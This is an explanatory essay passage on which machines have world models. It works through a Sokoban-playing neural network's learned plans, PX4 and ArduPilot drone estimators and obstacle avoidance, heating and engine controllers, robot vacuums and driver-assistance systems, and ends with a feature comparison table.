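Suppose one task on a robot is changing a person's estimated position from (4.0, 1.0) to (5.0, 2.0), in metres, after a correction from the camera. It has written only the first coordinate when an interrupt starts the collision check, which reads (5.0, 1.0), a position that no estimator calculated. Programmers prevent such errors by locking the data until an update is complete. Even then, a second processor may be using a copy from 0.2 seconds earlier, which lags ten centimetres behind if the person is walking at 0.5 m/s. One can describe this as a single model with a delay or as two slightly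 different models, and the choice makes no difference for engineering.

It is harder to decide where a controller ends, and the code on Adhau and colleagues' five-dollar chip doesn't settle it. Their controller needs estimates of the motor's speed and of any disturbance, and the equations for making them include a model of the motor. In their tests, a PC simulated the motor and sent the chip these estimates, along with the chip's own previous command. An interrupt on the chip collected the incoming characters, and the program then looked up the answer in its table. The chip alone has a table and no model, but the chip together with the PC's estimating software has a state estimator with a model of the motor. The chip's code is the same whichever of these counts as the controller.

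Engineers can draw a system's boundary wherever it suits them, but a theory of consciousness needs a rule for drawing it. Integrated information theory offers one. Theories that only require "a system" with a world model usually don't, which makes them hard to apply to a robot that gets its map by radio from a computer in another building.

A map can also sit in memory without affecting anything. Suppose a cleaning robot builds a map of a flat but steers using only its bumper. The map isn't a world model as defined here, because the controller doesn't use it to act. To check, one could scramble the map, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski scrambled the thermostat's strip, and see whether any motor command changes. A short test can easily miss a rare use, such as a program that consults the map only when the battery is low. But whether the program ever uses the map is a matter of fact, and enough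 testing would settle it.

If the robot sends its map to the owner's phone, and the owner looks at the map and orders the robot to clean the kitchen, then the map guides the robot through a person. Whether the map is now the robot's world model depends on whether the owner counts as part of the controller.

### Plans that nobody programmed

In the examples so far, a programmer either wrote the model or left it out. In a controller that learns, there may be no line of code that could count as the model. A neural network's code is a generic series of multiplications and additions. Training doesn't change this code; it changes the weights, the numbers that the code multiplies by.

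*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its training was "model-free", meaning that nobody gave it a separate model of the game for predicting the results of its moves.

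The researchers suspected that the network stored two facts about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. To test this, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for one square, and predicted what would happen on that square later in the game. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what it would go on to do.

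The probes' outputs for all the squares together form a plan, which can be drawn on the board as arrows. The plans grew outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two parts met. Sometimes the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five moves, the plans improved during that time.

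A probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses, so they also changed the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which a box had a short and a long route to its target. Left alone, the network chose the short way. They then added to its internal activity the pattern that the probes had linked with "never" on squares along the short way, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long way. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long way, with random patterns of similar strength for comparison:

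| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same levels, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same levels, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results varied a lot between random patterns, but the difference is large in most comparisons, which is good evidence that the plans guide the player. For planning, Bush and colleagues also require that the network evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which a plan changed for the better.

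Other work on Sokoban networks helps fill this gap. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their network contained a plan, which predicted the player's moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walked the player in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game, and the network uses them to extend a plan square by square. When a plan runs into a problem, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another plan can replace it.

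The designers of these networks supplied no model, but the finished controllers have at least part of one. This is the reverse of the PI gains, which the engineer set using a model that the finished controller lacks. "Model-free" describes only how a network learned, so the term doesn't rule out a model inside it. The designers did help by choosing a network whose internal layout matches the squares of the board. This makes it easier for the network to learn a plan laid out in squares, and for researchers to find one.

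Finding such a model takes a lot of work, but it is an ordinary scientific problem, and researchers can test their answers by intervening. They also need a good guess about what to look for. Bush and colleagues guessed correctly that the network would store its plan square by square, and a probe based on a wrong guess might have found nothing in the same network. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a learned controller has no model. Success in Sokoban also does not show that a network tracks hidden things, because the whole board is visible at every move.

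## Which real devices have a world model?

Finding the plan inside a Sokoban network took trained probes and hundreds of specially built levels. Most products are easier to check, because engineers either wrote a model into the program or left it out, and the code or manual usually shows which. Drone autopilots are a good place to start because two widely used ones have public code.

### Twenty-five numbers in a drone

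PX4 is an open-source autopilot for drones and other small vehicles. Its navigation software is an extended Kalman filter, the same kind that the person-following robot uses for people. The manual lists what the filter estimates:

| What the numbers stand for | How many | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Which way the drone is tilted and facing | 4 | drone |
| Velocity | 3 | drone |
| Position | 3 | drone |
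| Constant errors of the gyroscopes | 3 | drone |
| Constant errors of the accelerometers | 3 | drone |
| The drone's own magnetism | 3 | drone |
| The Earth's magnetic field | 3 | surroundings |
| Wind | 2 | surroundings |
| Height of the ground | 1 | surroundings |

Nineteen of the 25 numbers describe the drone and six describe its surroundings. None describes a tree, a person or another drone. The filter also stores how uncertain each estimate is and how the errors are correlated, which takes roughly 300 more numbers.

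This program is much larger than a thermostat's. Riseborough (2020), in *PX4 State Estimation*, said it had about 8,000 lines of code and estimated 24 numbers at the time. The manual's index of stored values still stops at 24 and leaves out the height of the ground. ArduPilot, PX4's main open-source rival, made similar choices. Its *EKF2 Estimation System* describes an earlier filter with 24 states, which also estimated how much each gyroscope over- or under-measures a turn. Like PX4's filter, it had no entry for other objects.

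The magnetic entries show what such a filter can do that the heating program can't. A compass measures the Earth's field and the magnetism of the drone's own wiring and motors added together. Suppose the drone faces north and the compass measures 0.25 gauss along its nose. That could be 0.20 from the Earth and 0.05 from the drone, or any other pair with the same sum. If the drone turns to face south, the Earth's part changes sign and the drone's part doesn't:

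0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 facing north

−0.20 + 0.05 = −0.15 facing south

Only one pair fits both readings. PX4's manual therefore notes that the filter can work out the compass error only while the drone is rotating. The same problem arose in the heating program with cold weather and open windows, but its integral term had only one number for both. The filter has a separate number for each cause and keeps both after the turn.

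### From an estimate to the motors

A stored number belongs to a world model only if the controller uses it to act, so it is worth following one through the program. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show a chain of control loops, each of which sets the target for the next. Suppose a drone with four rotors should hover at a fixed point with its nose to the north, and the filter estimates that it is half a metre too far south. With round numbers for the gains, and without the smoothing and the integral and derivative terms, the steps are:

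1. The position loop multiplies the error of 0.5 m by a gain of 1 per second and asks for a speed of 0.5 m/s northwards.
2. The filter estimates that the drone is already moving north at 0.1 m/s. The velocity loop multiplies the missing 0.4 m/s by a gain of 2 per second and asks for an acceleration of 0.8 m/s².
3. A drone of this type accelerates by leaning. To get 0.8 m/s² it has to lean by the angle whose tangent is 0.8/9.8, which is 4.7°.
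4. The filter estimates that the drone is level. The attitude loop multiplies the missing 4.7° by a gain of 6 per second and asks the nose to drop at 28° per second.
5. The rate loop compares this with the gyroscope's reading, after subtracting the gyroscope error that the filter has estimated, and asks for a twisting force.

The last piece of software, which PX4's *Modules Reference* calls the control allocator, turns the twisting force and total thrust into motor commands. The rear rotors speed up, the front ones slow down, and the drone tips north.

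The autopilot's filter is an elaborate estimator, and all four control loops use its estimates, so they clearly guide the machine. But the loops use proportional and PID control, as in the heated room. None of them predicts and compares the results of different commands, so the autopilot has no planner in this mode.

The loops run fast. According to PX4, most drivers for the inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers) take a reading 1,000 times a second and publish the combined result 250 times a second. In the forum thread *V1.16 SensorCombined uOrb message rate limited to 200Hz*, a user of a recent version found publishing limited to 200 times a second and raised the limit by changing a setting. According to Parrot's *Drone controller*, the software that estimates a commercial drone's position, velocity and attitude and calculates its commands runs at 200 cycles a second.

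Even the wind estimate can affect the rotors' thrust. Air flowing past the drone changes the pressure at its barometer, which makes the height reading wrong. If the filter estimates the wind, it can correct this error, and the loop that sets the thrust uses the corrected height.

### When the satellites disappear

The filter's predictions depend on the inertial sensors. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes the procedure, which is much the same in both autopilots. The program adds up the measured turning rates to get the drone's angle, uses that angle to convert the measured accelerations into north, east and down, and corrects for gravity. It then adds up the accelerations to get the velocity, and adds up the velocity to get the position. The filter assumes that the remaining quantities, such as the wind, change slowly.

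If the satellite signal fails, this calculation continues, but its errors grow quickly. An uncorrected accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² shifts the estimated position by ½ × 0.05 × 10² = 2.5 m after ten seconds and by 90 m after a minute. Other information can slow the drift. Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies east at 15 m/s through the air, and satellite positions have shown that it covers only 12 m/s over the ground. The filter calculates a headwind of 3 m/s. Without satellites, it can combine this stored wind estimate with the measured airspeed to estimate that the drone will cover 720 m in the next minute. Airspeed alone would give 900 m. If the wind drops by 1 m/s, the estimate falls behind the drone's true position by 60 m a minute, and nothing reveals the error until another source of position returns.

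So the filter keeps estimating things it can no longer measure, and it passes Clark and Grush's test with the satellite receiver disconnected. It would not pass with the inertial sensors disconnected, because PX4 requires them in every mode. The filter's prediction also doesn't use motor commands, so it is not a forward model, which predicts the result of a proposed action. It can't be used to predict what would happen if the drone leaned left instead of right. The body models for planning a movement and for tracking it are often separate pieces of software, and this autopilot has only the one for tracking.

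Even when every sensor works, the drone has to make a small prediction because readings arrive late. Each sensor has its own delay, so the main filter works on readings from slightly in the past, and a second, simpler filter uses the latest inertial data to bring the result up to the present. If the slowest sensor lags by 0.2 seconds and the drone is flying at 10 m/s, the main filter's position is two metres behind.

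PX4 can also run several filters at once. A drone with two sets of inertial sensors and two compasses can run four, one for each combination, and a selector uses the one whose predictions best match its sensor readings. PX4 allows up to 16 filters, though the developers reported only that four ran comfortably in tests on one common processor. The selector compares estimates of the present, so it doesn't satisfy the fifth of the six features, which concerns actions.

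Checking a reading against a prediction works only if the prediction is right. PX4's filter can't detect a false satellite position when the drone starts up, because it has nothing to compare the position with. A person has to notice that the drone is in the wrong place on the map.

### Obstacles that are not objects

A drone flying indoors can use a downward distance sensor to measure its height. Suppose it is hovering two metres above the floor and drifts over a table 75 cm high. The sensor now measures 1.25 m, but the filter has predicted 2 m and may reject the reading as faulty. If this sensor is the drone's active source of height, the filter resets its height to match the sensor after five seconds of disagreement. If the drone has another source, the filter marks the distance sensor as faulty and continues without it. In both cases, the program registers an error but creates no record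 of a table.

The owner can add a very simple record of obstacles. PX4's *Collision Prevention* describes an optional program that slows a drone down before it hits something. The program divides the area around the drone into 72 sectors of 5° each, and stores a distance in centimetres for each sector and the time of the last observation. (An older passage on the same page gives 36 sectors.) PX4 uses different codes for "no obstacle" and "unknown", so the program can distinguish an empty direction from one that no sensor covers.

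A person walking around the drone five metres away crosses one sector in about a third of a second. The short distance disappears from one sector and appears in the next, but the program doesn't record that the same person caused both readings. It doesn't track objects, so it can't predict where the person will be next. It stores only a ring of distances from the drone and doesn't calculate relations between obstacles.

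This difference shows most clearly when sensors fail. If the drone loses its satellite signal, it estimates its own position and may fly on. If it loses all its distance readings for half a second, it won't move sideways, and after five seconds it switches to holding its position. In ordinary use, it also won't move in a direction its sensors don't cover. It can't predict the obstacles, so stopping is the safe response. An owner can change a setting so that the drone flies freely in uncovered directions, treating them as empty.

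ArduPilot offers more. In its simplest form of obstacle avoidance, ArduPilot's *Copter Object Avoidance* explains, the program stores only the nearest distance and its angle in each of eight sectors, and uses the drone's speed and greatest deceleration to stop two metres from a fence. At constant deceleration *a*, the highest safe speed at a distance *d* is

*v* = √(2*a*(*d* − 2))

With a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², this allows a speed of 5 m/s at a distance of seven metres, 3.2 m/s at four metres, and zero at two metres. The calculation predicts the drone's own braking and assumes the fence is stationary.

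A further option plans a way round. ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance with Bendy Ruler* describes a program that probes many directions around the vehicle and picks one that is open enough and still leads towards the destination. It typically looks five metres ahead and keeps two metres clear of obstacles. If there is a post four metres straight ahead, a path that turns aside by an angle *θ* passes it at a distance of 4 sin *θ*:

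| Direction | Distance from the post |
|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.0 m |
| 10° to one side | 0.7 m |
| 20° | 1.4 m |
| 30° | 2.0 m |

The program would reject the first three and could accept the fourth. This is a real comparison of possible actions, although it simulates very little.

The same option can use a database of obstacles, which keeps each one for a set number of seconds after it leaves the sensor's view. Project Quiver, a drone project that uses this software, allows 100 stored points and keeps each for three seconds. The entry for a post stays correct, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s has moved 4.2 m by the time their entry expires, and the drone has been avoiding an empty spot. Stored entries can also be wrong from the start. ArduPilot's *Proximity Sensors (landing page)* warns that the program may store sensor noise as obstacles, so that the vehicle suddenly begins to avoid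 things that don't exist. Among other things, philosophers require a representation to be capable of this kind of error.

### Heating and engines

Heating, engine, cleaning and driving systems come in many versions, so the descriptions from here on are of common designs, and individual products differ.

An on/off thermostat stores only a single bit, which can't replace a missing sensor reading. If the sensor breaks in an obvious way, such as a cut wire, an electronic thermostat can display an error and switch the heating off.

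Many programmable thermostats have a function called optimum start. The occupants set when they want the room to be warm, and the controller calculates when to switch the heating on. In the heated room, warming from 15 to 20 °C takes 24 minutes when it is 0 °C outside. A controller that has learned this from earlier mornings stores a warming rate of about 12 degrees an hour and switches the heating on at 6:36 to reach 20 °C by 7:00.

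On the first morning at −5 °C, the controller starts at 6:36 again, and the room has reached only 18.3 °C by 7:00. Reaching 20 °C takes 42 minutes, a rate of about 7 degrees an hour. If it averages the old and new rates, it will start at about 6:30 the next day. A version with an outdoor thermometer could store a separate rate for cold days, or calculate the rate from the room's heat loss.

The controller uses the stored rate to make a prediction, and the rate is about the building even when the heater is off. But it is a single number that combines the effects of the heater, the walls and the weather, and the controller may update it only once a day. The controller also usually calculates one starting time rather than comparing several. That makes it simpler than the predictive heating controller, which compared nine sequences of commands.

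The control unit of a petrol engine stores far more numbers, most of them in calibration tables. Engineers run the engine on a test bench and record, for example, how much air enters a cylinder at each combination of speed and pressure. On the road, the control unit looks up the amount of air and calculates the fuel, which each cylinder of a four-stroke engine needs 25 times a second at 3,000 revolutions a minute. Like the explicit predictive controller's table, these tables are engineers' work, and reading them may involve no prediction.

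Some of the other calculations do involve a model. In engines that inject fuel into the intake port, part of the fuel lands on the port's wall and evaporates later. No sensor measures this film, so the program estimates it. If a fraction *X* of the injected fuel *f* hits the wall and the film *m* evaporates with a time constant *τ*, then

d*m*/d*t* = *Xf* − *m*/*τ*

Suppose *X* is 0.3, *τ* is half a second, and a cylinder has been receiving 400 mg of fuel a second. The film has settled at 0.3 × 400 × 0.5 = 60 mg, and 120 mg evaporates from it every second. The driver then presses the pedal, and the cylinder needs 800 mg a second. If the program injects 800, only 560 reaches the cylinder directly, and with the 120 from the film the total is 680, which is 15% too little. A program that keeps track of the film injects 971, so that 680 arrives directly and the total is 800, and then reduces the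 amount as the film grows.

This is a stored estimate of a hidden quantity, updated many times a second, with a rule for how it changes. It has the second and third features as clearly as the estimate of a person behind a pillar does, although few people would call an estimate of 60 mg of petrol a world model.

Other stored numbers in the same unit are more like the integral term. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust shows whether the mixture has too much or too little fuel, and the program gradually adjusts a correction, called the fuel trim, which stays stored when the engine is off. A trim of +8% can mean an air leak, a weak fuel pump or a dirty airflow sensor, and a mechanic has to find out which. If the airflow sensor fails completely, many control units turn on a warning light and use a model to estimate the airflow from the throttle position and engine speed, which is accurate enough to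 keep the engine running for the drive home.

### Two vacuum cleaners

A simple robot vacuum drives until its bumper touches something, then turns and drives on. It may also follow walls or drive in spirals. It stores little more than its current behaviour and a few timers, and no stored value represents a wall or a room. If the bumper jams, the robot has no other way to detect walls.

Such a robot can still clean well if it has enough time. Suppose it covers 4% of the floor each minute, in places chosen at random. After an hour, it will have missed 0.96⁶⁰, or about 9%, of the floor. A robot that never covered the same spot twice would finish in 25 minutes, which is the practical reason for giving a robot a map.

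A mapping vacuum builds a world model with a laser scanner or a camera while working out its own position on the map. If it divides a flat of 10 by 8 metres into 5 cm squares, it has to mark 32,000 squares as free, blocked or unknown. Many of these vacuums keep the map for the next day, divide it into rooms and let the owner name them. The robot can then act on information about a kitchen that its sensors can't detect from the hall. It compares routes on the map to get there, and records where it has been to avoid covering the same ground twice.

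If someone covers the scanner, the robot can estimate its position from its wheels for a while, but wheels slip on carpets, and a 2% slip makes the estimate wrong by 20 cm after ten metres. If someone carries the robot to another room, its stored position is wrong, and it has to match what it now senses against the map. The robot does much less to model moving things. A cat may block a few squares of the map for a moment and then vanish from it, without the robot ever predicting where the cat is going. Some newer models use a camera to recognise objects such as cables and shoes, mainly to avoid them.

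By most of the features, a robot that maps its world is a more complete model-based controller than a drone that can hover in a gusty wind. Klein and Barron link experience to a particular process, which they expected such robots to lack even though they accepted that the robots map their world.

### Cars that keep a list

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed, or at a set distance from the car in front. Its radar typically takes measurements ten to twenty times a second. The software turns them into an object list, which contains a track for each of up to several dozen objects. Each track records at least the object's distance, sideways position and relative speed.

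The controller has to choose the right track, so it has to predict the car's own path. A car doing 30 m/s in a bend and turning at 0.05 radians per second is on a circle with a radius *R* of 30/0.05 = 600 m. At a distance *d* ahead, the circle is about *d*²/(2*R*) to the side of a straight line. At 60 m, that is 3 m, almost the width of a lane. A controller that assumed a straight path would brake for a car in the next lane and ignore the car in its own lane.

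Once it has chosen, it applies a simple rule, such as keeping a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 45 m at this speed. The last stage may be an ordinary PI loop that compares no alternatives. If the radar briefly loses the car in front, the software can keep tracking it by predicting its position, as the person-following robot does. When snow covers the radar, the system normally switches itself off and returns control to the driver.

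An automated-driving system does the same for everything near the road. Its tracks also include the size, heading and type of each road user, and it may predict several possible futures for each, with probabilities. It relates the tracks to lanes, crossings and traffic lights, and a planner then compares possible paths for the car. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 10 m ahead and may step out. With half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 13.3 m to stop from 10 m/s, but only 6 m from 6 m/s. A planner that accounts for the pedestrian stepping out, even as the less likely future, will slow the car before the pedestrian has moved.

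To predict where an object is going, a system has to keep a single track of it over time. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and the short histories that remained were not enough to show that she was crossing.

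Such a system usually has cameras and radar, and often laser scanners, so when one sensor fails it can often continue with the others. If the remaining sensors aren't enough, it needs a plan for stopping safely, which it has to carry out partly from its last estimates of the road and the traffic.

### The devices side by side

The table shows which of the six features each of these designs has. "Usually no" means that common products differ, and "partly" means that a device has the feature in a weak form.

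| Device | Persists | Not now sensed | Predicts | Objects and relations | Compares actions | Models itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off thermostat | yes | disputed | no | no | no | no |
| Optimum-start heating | yes | yes | yes | no | usually no | disputed |
| Engine control unit | yes | yes | yes | no | usually no | disputed |
| PX4, basic flight | yes | yes | partly | no | no | yes |
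| PX4 with collision prevention | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| ArduPilot with Bendy Ruler | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Random robot vacuum | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Mapping robot vacuum | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adaptive cruise control | yes | yes | yes | yes | usually no | yes |
| Automated driving | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two entries are disputed because the answer depends on what counts as part of the machine. If the machine is only the engine control unit, the engine is part of its surroundings, and the unit's estimate of the petrol film is part of a world model. If the machine is the whole car, that estimate is part of a self-model, and the unit has hardly any model of the world. The optimum-start controller is disputed for the same reason, since the warming rate it uses depends partly on the heater, which could be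 counted as part of the machine or part of its surroundings.

All of these devices have persistence, but the random vacuum meets no other criterion. Whether the thermostat has the second feature is disputed, and the remaining devices all have it, including the engine. If separate objects are required, the engine and the basic autopilot fail, but the cruise control still qualifies. If the criterion is comparing actions, the cruise control usually fails too, while ArduPilot with Bendy Ruler qualifies. The basic autopilot qualifies again under a theory that requires a model of the machine itself. Only automated driving and the mapping vacuum fully meet every criterion, though the vacuum stores almost nothing about things that move.

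The features still follow a pattern. Every device here that has to keep track of its position has a model of itself, which fits Merker's argument that an animal that moves about must separate its own motion from the world's. Holland and Goodman expected the world model to come first and the self-model later, but the autopilot has a detailed model of its own motion and almost none of other things, because staying level is difficult even in an empty sky. These ten designs are a small sample, picked for their differences, so they can show that a device may have some of the features without the others, but not how often this happens.

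A "yes" for a feature may also apply to only some of the things a device deals with. PX4's filter predicts the drone's motion but nothing about a passer-by. ArduPilot's database keeps obstacles that have gone out of view but treats them as stationary. It would be more accurate to ask about each feature separately for the machine's body, fixed surroundings and moving things, which would turn six questions into as many as eighteen.

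For ArduPilot, the answers can change during a flight. Bendy Ruler compares possible directions when the drone is flying itself or returning home, but not when a pilot steers it by hand, although the sensors and processor are the same. The owner can also set the size of the obstacle database to zero before take-off, which removes the drone's record of obstacles that have gone out of view.
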